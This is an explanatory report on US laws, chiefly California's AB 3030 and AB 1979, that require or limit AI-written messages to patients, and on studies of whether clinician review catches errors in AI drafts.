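# Laws that require telling patients when AI is used to communicate with them, and the evidence on whether they work

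## How AI came to write to patients, and why lawmakers required disclosure

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to tell patients that artificial intelligence (AI) wrote a message to them, is talking with them, or plays some part in their care. It does not by itself require the patient's agreement. Since 2024, a growing number of US states and some national governments have imposed this duty on clinics, hospitals and companies that run health chatbots. The laws followed the spread of generative AI, which produces new text, speech, images or video and includes the large language models behind ChatGPT. It is unclear whether the notices prevent harm or mostly change who bears the legal risk.

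### Where patients meet generative AI

Hospitals began using generative AI to draft replies to patients because they were receiving more messages than their staff could answer. Patients and clinicians exchange these messages through a portal in the health system's online record. Nearly 90% of US health systems have a portal, according to Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, and message volume rose 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and stayed high. Clinicians answer many of these messages after hours, and researchers have linked the load to burnout. According to *AI generated draft replies integrated into health records*, UC San Diego Health was among the first to work with Epic Systems, a large vendor of health-record software, on building AI drafts into the record itself. By about 2024, 150 health systems and medical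 groups were generating a million drafts a month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting*.

Health care organizations also use AI to explain test results to patients. At the Houston system Memorial Hermann (2026), Epic's tool drafts a plain-language comment while the clinician looks at a laboratory or imaging result, and staff have used it for more than 55,000 messages. The hospital reports that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up questions when the clinician had started from a draft. If clinicians use drafts mainly for simple results, some of that difference is not due to AI. The laboratory company Quest Diagnostics (2026) went further and gave patients a chat feature, built on Google's Gemini, that immediately answers questions about up to five years of their results.

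AI voice agents now handle routine phone calls. MUSC Health in South Carolina uses one on its pharmacy line to ask callers questions and determine which pharmacy fills their prescription (HIT Consultant, 2026). Phone calls remain an important way into care for people with low literacy and for many on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, according to Rock Health's *Will agentic AI expand access—or widen gaps?* These callers need a notice they can understand by listening.

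Health systems also run their own chatbots. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026) describes one in the patient portal that answers questions using the patient's chart and can add a parent asking about a child's pink eye to the queue for a video visit. Consumer products, such as ChatGPT Health and Microsoft's Copilot Health, are available outside the clinic. In June 2026, 51% of US adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they use AI chatbots, and a quarter of adults said they use them to diagnose symptoms. People who open ChatGPT usually know that an AI is answering, but patients who open a message from their doctor's office may not know whether a person or an AI wrote it.

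### How an AI draft becomes a message

Emory Healthcare, a Georgia health system that receives about 8,000 requests for medical advice through its portal each day, was an early user of Epic's drafting tool. *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) describes how it works there. Software sorts each incoming patient message into one or more of 16 categories, such as medication, results or scheduling. In specialties that use automatic routing, administrative questions go straight to administrative staff.

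The software then assembles a prompt, the set of instructions and information that the language model works from. The prompt contains short rules on behavior, such as "Be brief," and data from the patient's record. A question about changing a dose after a blood test counts as both medication and results, so the software includes the rules and data for both categories. The model writes a reply and leaves a marker wherever the clinician needs to add something. Emory began with GPT-3.5 in 2024 and moved to GPT-5.1 in April 2026.

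A physician, nurse or other qualified staff member then opens the message with the draft beside it and can edit, send or ignore the draft. Emory gives access only to staff who have completed a training course, passed a quiz and attested that they understand the tool's limits. Its policy is to telephone patients whose messages mention symptoms that need investigation. WashU IT says that the tool at BJC HealthCare and Washington University in St. Louis likewise never sends anything itself, and that a member of the care team always reviews, edits or discards the draft.

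Emory's original prompt told the model to "Act as if you are the Healthcare Provider" and to write as someone well acquainted with the patient, so the draft imitates the clinician's voice by design. Staff also decide what the model leaves out. After the April 2026 upgrade, drafts kept anticipating that symptoms would get worse, and Emory added a rule against precautionary advice on urgent care unless the prompt specifically called for it. Both choices matter for disclosure because a patient reading the final message would have no way to know about them.

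It is uncertain how many of these drafts reach patients. In the live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used between 12% and about 36% of them. At one site, only 2.6% went out with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that uptake was low and nearly all drafts needed editing. But the trials mostly used GPT-4, and Snider reports that later models wrote more complete and relevant drafts, so the older percentages may understate current use.

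### Disclosure, consent and human review

Disclosure, which informs the patient, is one of three protections that public discussion often confuses. It can be a message label marking one communication as AI-generated; a one-time notice, usually given at the start of care, that AI is in use; or an identity disclosure, in which a chatbot or voice agent states that it is not human. None of these requires anyone to offer an alternative.

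Patients who must give consent can also refuse it, at least in principle. The older legal doctrine of informed consent requires clinicians to disclose the facts material to a patient's decision before treating them, but it developed around treatments, and a reply about a refill is not clearly a treatment.

Patients may never learn that a clinician reviewed an AI-drafted message. At BJC, the software that records visits and drafts notes runs with the patient's permission, while the safeguard BJC's managers describe for message drafts is the clinician's approval. A legislature can also accept human review in place of disclosure. Ashoo (2026) notes in *Disclosure Without Control* that California's AB 3030 waives its labeling requirement when a licensed provider has read and reviewed the AI's text. Under such an exemption, a reply that had gone through Emory's process would need no label.

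### What patients know

The case for disclosure rests partly on evidence that patients want to be told when AI is used in their care, but few say they have been. Pew surveyed 3,488 US adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) reported that 72% think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI in their care. Only 16% said that, to the best of their knowledge, a provider had ever done so, while 37% said no and 46% were not sure.

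Most people want to be told about many uses of AI in their care. Around 80% would want to know if AI made a diagnosis, analyzed a scan or explained a lab result, 72% if it took notes, and 56% even if it only scheduled the appointment. Most (63%) would also like more say over whether AI is used at all.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organization, reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Subtracting the earlier 16% from this 81% does not give the share of patients who were not told about AI use.

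The 81% headline figure in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) combines the 72% of respondents who named at least one of 17 applications that they use with another 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered. The most common application, at 39%, was summarizing medical research and standards of care, which a physician can do without entering anything about a particular patient. Only 19% used AI to draft portal replies, up from 9% in 2024.

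The surveys also measure different things. The AMA asked physicians about their current use of AI anywhere in their practice, while Pew asked patients about any use they believed had ever occurred in their own care. One physician may use AI for a handful of patients or for thousands, so the share of physicians using it is a poor guide to the share of patients affected. Pew's sample represents the adult population, while the AMA's 1,692 respondents were volunteers, some of whom answered only part of the questionnaire.

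Ashoo, a physician who makes the same comparison, acknowledges that the surveys measured different things but still sees the gap as a sign that few patients know about the AI around them. The 46% who answered "not sure" are better evidence for that view, because that figure doesn't depend on a comparison with physicians.

### Why lawmakers stepped in

State legislatures introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 29 became law in 20 states, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). By the end of July, the total was 33 laws in 22 states (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). The subjects were much the same as in 2025, and many of the laws don't concern disclosure to patients. Chatbots accounted for 86 bills and eight laws, and most of those laws require disclosure that the chatbot is AI. AI in clinical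 care accounted for 46 bills and seven laws, and insurers' use of AI for 45 bills and six laws. States also introduced about 20 bills on liability for harm from AI but had passed none by mid-year.

When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it, they ranked clear liability rules first and disclosure to patients last. However, this ranking reflects what would persuade doctors to use AI, whereas the usual arguments for disclosure concern the patient.

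One of those arguments is that respect for autonomy entitles people to know how their care is produced so that they can make their own decisions about it. In a JAMA article that Ashoo quotes, Mello and colleagues make the obligation to notify patients depend on how serious the physical risk is and whether patients have a meaningful opportunity to act on the notice. An AI scheduler would rarely require a notice under that test, although more than half of Pew's respondents want one.

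Another argument for disclosure is that patients are deceived without it, because they will assume that a doctor wrote any reply sent under the doctor's name. Reading closely may not help them tell. Hu and colleagues describe a project in which five patient advisers could not tell AI text from human text in 76% of messages, and a survey in which 392 laypeople identified the author correctly about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

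Supporters also want patients to be able to reach a human. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 78% of adults would accept AI translating for a patient, but twice as many wanted a human to do a final review as would let the AI work alone. The need is clearest with chatbots. Epic's portal assistant does not show its transcripts to the care team, so a patient who tells it about chest pain would be wrong to assume that a nurse will read the exchange. A notice can correct that assumption, but it also needs to say how to reach the nurse.

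The remaining argument for disclosure is about safety. Patients know things about themselves that their records may lack, and a patient who knows that AI wrote a message might read it more carefully and catch an error. Of all the arguments, this one relates most directly to harm, and it also depends most on the patient's effort.

### From notice to avoided harm

Suppose an AI draft tells a woman to keep taking a drug that her latest kidney test shows she should stop, and the clinician who approves the draft misses the mistake. For a disclosure mandate to protect her, all of the following has to happen:

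1. She sees the notice.
2. She understands that AI wrote the advice, and that such advice can be wrong.
3. She doubts this message in particular.
4. She checks it with someone who can recognize the error.
5. The correction reaches her before the drug injures her.

Because each step depends on the ones before it, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, the notice would prevent the injury in about 33% of such cases. At 50% per step, it would do so in about 3%. Moderate losses at each step can therefore leave little protection, though these percentages are illustrations, not estimates.

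The form of the notice affects how disclosure can fail. If a message is exempt from labeling because a human reviewed it, the patient sees no label. If she signed a one-time notice months earlier, she may have forgotten it, and it does not identify which messages used AI. Even patients who know AI was used may not understand how. Among adults in Pew's survey who knew that a provider had used AI in their care, 22% said they understood extremely or very well how it was used, and 32% said not too well or not at all.

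The third step is probably the hardest, because a label on every AI message doesn't show patients which one is wrong. Experiments on trust can measure whether a label lowers people's opinion of a message, but not whether it helps them notice the wrong drug. If one labeled message in a hundred contained a dangerous error, patients who questioned every message would send 99 unnecessary queries for each useful one, adding to the inbox workload that the AI was meant to reduce. Patients who stopped following labeled advice would usually be ignoring correct advice.

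## California's label on clinical messages written by AI

California requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to label clinical messages that generative AI wrote and to tell the patient how to reach a person. The requirement comes from Assembly Bill (AB) 3030, which took effect on January 1, 2025, as section 1339.75 of the state's Health and Safety Code. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt.

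### Who must label, and which messages

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics, solo physicians' offices and group practices. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), health facilities admit people for 24 hours or longer and include hospitals, nursing facilities and hospices, while clinics provide outpatient care. The law does not list insurers, pharmacies, laboratories or technology companies. A laboratory company that explains results in its own chat feature, as Quest does, would have to label the answers only if it also counted as a clinic.

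These organizations must label a written or spoken communication if generative AI produced it and it pertains to "patient clinical information," which the statute defines as information about a patient's health status. The definition excludes administrative matters such as scheduling and billing. Clinical messages need the same label regardless of risk, whether they report a normal cholesterol test or tell a patient to double a dose of insulin.

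AB 3030 applies only when AI writes the message. If a physician relies on AI to read a scan and then types the result to the patient herself, the law doesn't require her to disclose the AI, although most adults in Pew's survey would want to know about that use. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the law's scope as "narrow, use-based" in *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities*.

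### Where the label goes

The position of the disclaimer depends on the medium. In letters, emails and other occasional messages, it must appear prominently at the beginning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put patient portal messages in this group. In continuous online chats and in videos, the disclaimer must stay prominently displayed throughout. In audio, the AI or a recording must speak it at the start and end. Medical regulators count voicemails as audio, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). Each communication needs its own disclaimer, so a patient who gets an unreviewed AI message every week should see the disclaimer every week.

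The legislature did not prescribe any wording. "This message was generated by AI" would apparently satisfy the statute, even without a warning that AI makes mistakes or any indication of which statements to check.

The message must also include clear instructions for contacting a human provider, an employee or another "appropriate person." This may help patients avoid "doom loops" of automated replies, as Future of Privacy Forum expects, but the statute sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the person who answers to have clinical training, so the front desk's phone number may be enough. An earlier draft, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), required instructions for communicating directly with a provider and defined "directly" as without AI-generated responses. The final law has no such definition, so a patient who follows the instructions and writes back could receive a second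 AI draft, which will have no label if a nurse has approved it.

### What "read and reviewed" leaves open

A clinic does not have to include the label or the contact instructions if a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed the AI's text.

The exemption for messages that a clinician has read and reviewed is defensible, because a clinician who approves a draft adopts it as her own, as she would a template or a trainee's reply, and a label might lead patients to discount advice that a professional stands behind. But this reasoning depends on a real review, which the statute does not define. It pairs "read" with "reviewed," which suggests that reviewing means more than reading, but it does not require the clinician to open the chart, compare the draft with the latest results or spend any minimum time. A physician could therefore claim the exemption after glancing at a draft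 for five seconds.

The law also sets few limits on who may review a message. A provider is anyone with a license or certificate under Division 2 of the Business and Professions Code, which covers nurses, pharmacists and dentists as well as physicians. Nothing in section 1339.75 requires the reviewer to know the patient or be qualified in the subject of the message. Other laws limit what each profession may do, but the legislature could have included such a limit here, as it did two years later in AB 1979, which refers to a provider "acting within their scope of practice." Medical assistants generally hold no license of this kind, so their approval would not remove the need for a label.

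The statute also doesn't say when the provider must review the message. *California passes novel law governing generative AI in healthcare*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, takes the exemption to cover messages that a provider reviews before they are sent. That is surely right, since a review after sending could not protect a patient who had already acted on the advice.

California's labeling law also doesn't require a clinic to record that a review took place, who did it or when, or to keep the original draft for comparison with the message it sent. Portal software may log the click that released a message, but that click is evidence that someone approved the message and only weak evidence that they read it. The law doesn't require any agency to audit reviews or clinics to report them. If a hospital stopped reviewing its drafts and sent them without labels, its patients would see the same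 kind of unlabeled messages as before.

Under the exemption, patients' remaining protection therefore depends on how often clinicians catch a draft's mistakes. Mia Bonta, the Assembly member behind AB 1979, has argued that keeping a human in the loop "is not a panacea."

### Four messages

The table applies AB 3030 to four messages that a California patient might receive.

| Message | Label and contact instructions? | Why |
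|---|---|---|
| A clinic's AI explains a kidney test, and nobody reviews the text | Yes | The clinic is covered and the text concerns the patient's health status |
| The same explanation, after a nurse has read and reviewed it | No | The human-review exemption applies |
| An AI-written reminder of Tuesday's appointment | No | Scheduling is an administrative matter |
| A consumer app answers a question about the kidney test, with no clinic involved | No | The app's developer is not a covered organization |

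The patients in the first two rows read the same words, but only the patient whose message nobody reviewed gets a warning that AI wrote it. If the explanation describes falling kidney function as normal and the nurse misses the error, the other patient gets the same wrong information without the warning. The legislature assumed that nurses would usually catch such errors.

If the AI adds to the reminder that the patient should stop her blood thinner five days before the procedure, the message now concerns her health and probably needs a label, unless a provider reviews it. Clinics that automate scheduling messages would have to watch for added health advice like this. Other California laws may apply to the app, including AB 489, on AI that implies it holds a health care license, and SB 243, on companion chatbots.

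### How reviewed messages lost their label

The early drafts did not include the exemption. The version of April 11, 2024, which LegiScan reproduces, required clinics to label AI-generated responses sent online or by telephone, and let a provider who had reviewed an online response add a note saying so. It also protected clinics and providers from licensing discipline if their only offense was failing to comply.

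That month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected to exempting clinics from discipline, arguing that this would encourage them to adopt the technology at the expense of patient safety. The committee saw the bill as a safety measure because patients who knew that AI had written an instruction could "apply an appropriate degree of skepticism" to it. It gave the hypothetical example of an AI assistant telling an elderly patient to swallow thirty Tylenol tablets, but acknowledged that nothing like this had yet happened. The committee's amendments removed the exemption and extended the bill to all written and verbal communications. They also made the note about human review compulsory, so a reviewed message would have to state both that AI generated it and that a human reviewed it.

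The bill's author, Assembly member Lisa Calderon, emphasized trust more. The *Legislative Analysis* (2024) by the Medical Board of California, which licenses and disciplines most of the state's physicians, quotes her fact sheet as saying that patients "struggle to understand who they are communicating with." The analysis, prepared for the board's May meeting, covered the broad version of the bill, and staff recommended supporting it.

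The marked-up text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) shows that the Senate narrowed the bill in June. By June 18 the duty applied only to clinical information, but reviewed messages still needed the double label. On June 27 the Senate removed the double label and exempted reviewed messages. The same amendment replaced the provision that made a violation a crime with licensing enforcement. The Medical Board's second *Legislative Analysis* (2024), from August, lists the new exemption among the recent changes but still describes the double label as a requirement. The board supported the narrower bill too.

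In August the state's hospital and medical associations declared themselves neutral on the bill "as amended on June 27" (Farouk and Soares 2024, *AB 3030 (Calderon)*). They attributed their position to discussions with the bill's author and the latest amendment, and accepted that patients want to know whether a message "really came from" their provider. The telehealth trade group ATA Action (2024) supported the bill. The August board analysis identified no opponents, and Plural Policy records two Senate committee votes, 11–0 and 7–0.

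The June amendment removed the most informative label in any version of the bill, which would have stated that AI wrote the message and a human reviewed it. That label would have told patients how their message was written and given them a written claim of review that someone could later check. A patient who gets an unlabeled message today cannot tell whether her doctor wrote it, her doctor edited an AI draft, or the clinic illegally left off the label.

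### Enforcement

AB 3030 has no penalties of its own and relies on existing disciplinary systems. The state enforces it against hospitals and other licensed facilities through its facility licensing system, and against licensed clinics through the equivalent rules for clinics. The Medical Board or the Osteopathic Medical Board handles violations by physicians. The section does not contain a private right of action, which would let an injured patient sue under the statute.

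A group practice must label clinical messages written by AI, but the enforcement clause refers only to licensed facilities, licensed clinics and physicians. If a practice has no clinic license, the state would apparently have to act against individual doctors, who may not have chosen the software or set up its labels.

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of AB 1979, which the board's staff prepared for a meeting in August 2026, describes AB 3030's disclosure duty and the information the board had posted about it online, but mentions no disciplinary cases under the law. This is weak evidence that the boards have not enforced AB 3030, because the staff had no particular reason to list cases in a briefing on a different bill, and the briefing would not cover action against hospitals.

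A better reason to expect few cases is that patients are unlikely to complain about a missing label unless they already suspect that AI wrote the message. The board's staff evidently expected patients to start the enforcement process, since in 2024 they predicted minor enforcement costs "related to complaints" about licensees.

### AB 1979 and clinical work that requires a license

On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and regulates what AI may do instead of what patients must hear about it. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presented it as a way to let doctors "make the final call." The full text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), applies to the same four kinds of organization as AB 3030 and imposes three main rules on them:

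- They must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider can still exercise independent judgment when clinical decision support, meaning software that offers predictions or recommendations on diagnosis or treatment, informs a patient's care.
- They may not use AI to direct or guide unlicensed staff in clinical work that legally requires a license.
- They may not use AI to perform such work independently.

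The law does not apply to automated decision systems for documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment. Its examples are telling patients about updates to their records, generating reminders and helping patients find information they ask for.

AB 1979 met far more resistance than AB 3030 had. The California Nurses Association sponsored it, and the Medical Board of California listed 33 opponents, including Epic. Kaiser Permanente and the California Hospital Association, also on the list, opposed the bill unless it was amended. In March 2026 the bill would have barred AI from any activity requiring a professional's judgment, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). By late April it instead prohibited clinical decisions based solely on a decision support system's output, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026).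 The hospital association still urged a no vote in May, and Farouk (2026) argued for the association in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* that AI tools only assist clinicians.

Later amendments weakened the duty on professional judgment. The successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that the bill first dropped the requirement that a professional exercise independent judgment, and required only that the professional retain the ability to do so. It then required clinics to take only "reasonable steps" toward this. A doctor who could have overruled the software but never looked at its reasoning might satisfy the final version. However, the amendments also restored the outright ban on AI performing licensed work, with no "reasonable steps" qualifier.

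### Whether labeled messages will become unlawful

AB 3030 lets a clinic send unreviewed AI-written clinical messages as long as it labels them. From January, AB 1979 will probably make some of those messages illegal even with a label. A message's legality will depend on whether writing it counts as a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, and AB 1979 doesn't list those functions.

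In the view of the Medical Board of California, only a licensed natural person may practice medicine in the state, and AI may not do so, "including diagnosing and treating a patient." On that reading, labeling an AI diagnosis never made it lawful. AB 1979 adds an explicit prohibition aimed at the clinic that uses the software.

Suppose a clinic's AI writes to a patient about her potassium test, and no one reviews the message. If the message only gives her level as 5.6 and the top of the laboratory's normal range as 5.0, it passes on information, much like the record updates that AB 1979 permits. If it includes an instruction to stop taking her blood pressure drug, that is a treatment decision, and the clinic would very likely be breaking the law. A useful AI explanation can be harder to classify, such as one stating that a slightly high reading often comes from how the laboratory handled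 the sample and is probably nothing to worry about. Deciding that *this* patient need not worry takes judgment about her other conditions and medicines, even though the message may sound like patient education.

The legislature left AB 3030 in place, which is an argument against reading the other law as a broad ban. Labels for unreviewed clinical messages would have little purpose if clinics could no longer send those messages. The two laws are consistent if "patient clinical information" covers everything about a patient's health and only some of that information requires a license to communicate. A clinic could then send the potassium figure with a label, but not the advice about the drug.

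The exception for communication does not settle the middle case. It covers "automated decision systems," which AB 1979 defines as systems that issue simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation. A language model that writes three paragraphs about a blood test may not fit that definition. Even if it does, the exception does not extend to professional judgment, so the clinic would still have to determine whether the message involves it. No court has interpreted the provision because it is not yet in force.

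Enforcement may not resolve the matter quickly. The medical boards can discipline physicians, and a licensing board can seek an injunction where a violation amounts to practicing without a license. But the final law dropped language that could have made violations by facilities crimes, as the CalMatters digests show, and unlike AB 3030, it does not use the facility licensing system. The Medical Board's staff warned of "possible major litigation costs" if the board sought an injunction.

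Even so, a cautious clinic can respond by having a licensed provider approve every message that interprets a result. This review makes it hard to argue that the AI acted independently, and it also exempts the message from AB 3030's label requirement. If many clinics do this, patients will see fewer labels after January 2027, though AI may write as many of their messages as before. Whether patients are safer will depend on the quality of the reviews, which neither statute regulates.

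Consumer apps remain outside both sets of rules. AB 1979 brings companies that offer health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law, so an app that explains kidney tests will have to protect what users tell it. But the act treats those companies as health care providers only for the purposes of that law, so AB 3030 still doesn't require them to label their messages.

### Bias rules and the right to a human agent

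Two other laws signed in the same week also start on January 1, 2027. One of them, SB 503, concerns bias in clinical decision support. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* (2026), developers and the organizations that use their systems must make reasonable efforts to identify foreseeable biased effects and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Developers must also provide documentation on training data, testing and known risks. This disclosure goes to the hospital, which can evaluate a model before buying it, and not to patients.

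AB 1609 covers customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), such a business may not present its chatbot as human, and must disclose the chatbot's identity if a reasonable person would likely be misled. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must also make a good faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment for a call within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but customers cannot sue under AB 1609.

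Hospitals are exempt for nearly everything a patient would contact them about, including clinical care, scheduling, referrals, prior authorization and billing. The exemption names only hospitals, so the law seems to cover a laboratory company, telehealth firm or medical group over the revenue threshold when its chatbot handles customer service. Pharmacies have a separate option to return a call within one business hour.

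Patients at a large hospital therefore have a weaker right to reach a person than customers of a large retailer do. If the hospital's AI sends an unreviewed message about a kidney test, AB 3030 entitles the patient to instructions for contacting someone but sets no deadline for a reply. A customer disputing a charge with the retailer's chatbot can expect an agent within 15 minutes or an appointment by the next business day.

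## Whether clinician review catches the AI's errors

California's exemption for reviewed messages protects patients only if reviewers notice when a draft is wrong. Few researchers have tested whether they do, and in the most relevant experiment physicians missed most of the errors.

### An inbox with planted errors

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2025) tested whether physicians catch errors in AI drafts. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians edited the drafts as they saw fit and sent them within the simulation, and the researchers checked whether the edits had removed the errors.

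In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one fixed all four. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. In roughly a quarter of cases, then, the physician edited the draft but left the error in. Even so, 90% of the participants called the drafts trustworthy and 75% safe to use.

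The two-thirds figure is imprecise because it comes from 20 physicians and four errors. The physicians had no history with the simulated patients, and carelessness would harm no one, so they may do better in their own inboxes. However, nearly a quarter of the drafts in the experiment were faulty, and a physician who meets one dangerous draft in several hundred may be less alert to it. No one appears to have replicated the experiment with newer models.

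### How newer drafts go wrong

The most cited estimate of the danger of unedited drafts comes from a 2024 study in The Lancet Digital Health. Shan Chen's team had GPT-4, a model now several generations old, answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and radiation oncologists rated the drafts. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of the study, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

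Drafts have improved since then. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo et al., 2026) compared Epic's drafts with those from two of the Mayo Clinic's own systems. In each Mayo system, one model retrieves the relevant parts of the patient's record and another, either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the reply. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written each draft. They judged that about 70% of the Mayo drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. Both of Mayo's writing models are older than GPT-5.1, which Emory now uses, so the best current drafts may be better still.

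These ratings do not establish that the drafts were safe. Although the six clinicians had access to the patients' records, they agreed only weakly on which drafts were correct, with an agreement score of 0.25 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The same draft can therefore pass or fail depending on which clinician reviews it.

Some errors are hard to notice because they are omissions. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies by clinicians at a rural health system. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but three small models without special prompting or training did so in only 2% of drafts. Those models instead gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Suppose a patient writes that her new pills make her dizzy, and the draft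 explains that dizziness is a common side effect. Every sentence in the draft may be true, so the reviewer has to notice that it should first have asked whether she has fainted.

Clinicians seem to be better at rejecting obviously bad drafts than at noticing when a draft fails to direct the patient to more urgent care. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's patient portal. The checker flagged 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Wrong names, another patient's data and unanswered questions were less common in the drafts that clinicians used, but failures to direct the patient to more urgent care were slightly more common, by 1.1 percentage points.

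That last difference is weak evidence because clinicians used only 132 of the drafts and the checker made many mistakes. The clinicians may also have added the missing advice before sending. The lower overall error rate is stronger evidence, and it supports review because clinicians screened out many of the worst drafts when choosing which to use, before any editing.

### What health systems have measured

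Health systems have measured how clinicians use AI drafts much more often than whether the final messages are correct. At NYU Langone in New York, 75 health care professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they saw between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues found higher use at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, where physicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies in 2024.

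In more than half of the Groningen replies that started from an AI draft, physicians kept almost none of its text. They kept a substantial part of the draft in only about a quarter of all the replies, and in these they typically kept about 86% of its words.

AI drafts have saved clinicians little time. In Groningen, physicians who kept much of the draft took a median of 53 seconds to start their reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. But they then wrote faster, so the total times were almost the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* found that UC San Diego physicians with AI drafts also spent longer reading, replied no faster and sent longer messages. At NYU, clinicians were slightly faster with the draft, taking a median of 331 seconds when they used it and 355 when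 they did not, according to NYU Stern.

The extra reading time could mean that clinicians were checking the drafts, or only that they had more text to read. The Groningen study started timing when the physician last viewed the message, so it would miss a chart review done earlier. Timing also cannot show whether someone compared a dose with the latest blood test.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of safe use, but they measured adoption, editing and time. In the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, researchers who assessed harm generally asked clinicians to rate how harmful a draft could be and did not count injured patients. No one appears to have published a count of wrong AI-drafted messages that reached patients after review. The absence of reported injuries is weak evidence of safety, because a patient who takes the wrong dose may never learn that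 AI suggested it, and the clinic may not connect her injury to the draft.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists first described it in aviation, and studies have since found it in several medical tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

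The effect is sometimes smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate is low partly because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not change the rate, but it made the resulting errors larger. This is relevant to portal messages because clinicians answer many of them after hours.

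Physicians can also benefit from AI advice overall while accepting some bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

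Physicians who had started with the right answer usually abandoned it when they thought that at least one of the AI's citations supported its wrong answer. They kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought that none of the citations supported the wrong one. These physicians had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. A clinician who opens a portal message usually sees the AI's draft beside it before forming her own view, which may make her easier to sway.

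Fluent writing could have a similar effect to a convincing citation. Some of the German trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described fluent, plausible answers as a source of bias, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested the idea directly. In the Stanford data, clinicians tended to discard drafts with visible faults, such as a wrong name or a cold tone. As newer models stop making those mistakes, reviewers may lose the cues that prompted them to check more carefully.

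Checking a draft can also take more work than writing one. To verify a sentence about a patient's kidney function, the reviewer has to open the laboratory results, find the right date and perhaps check the medication list. People defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and the AI's explanations do not reliably help.

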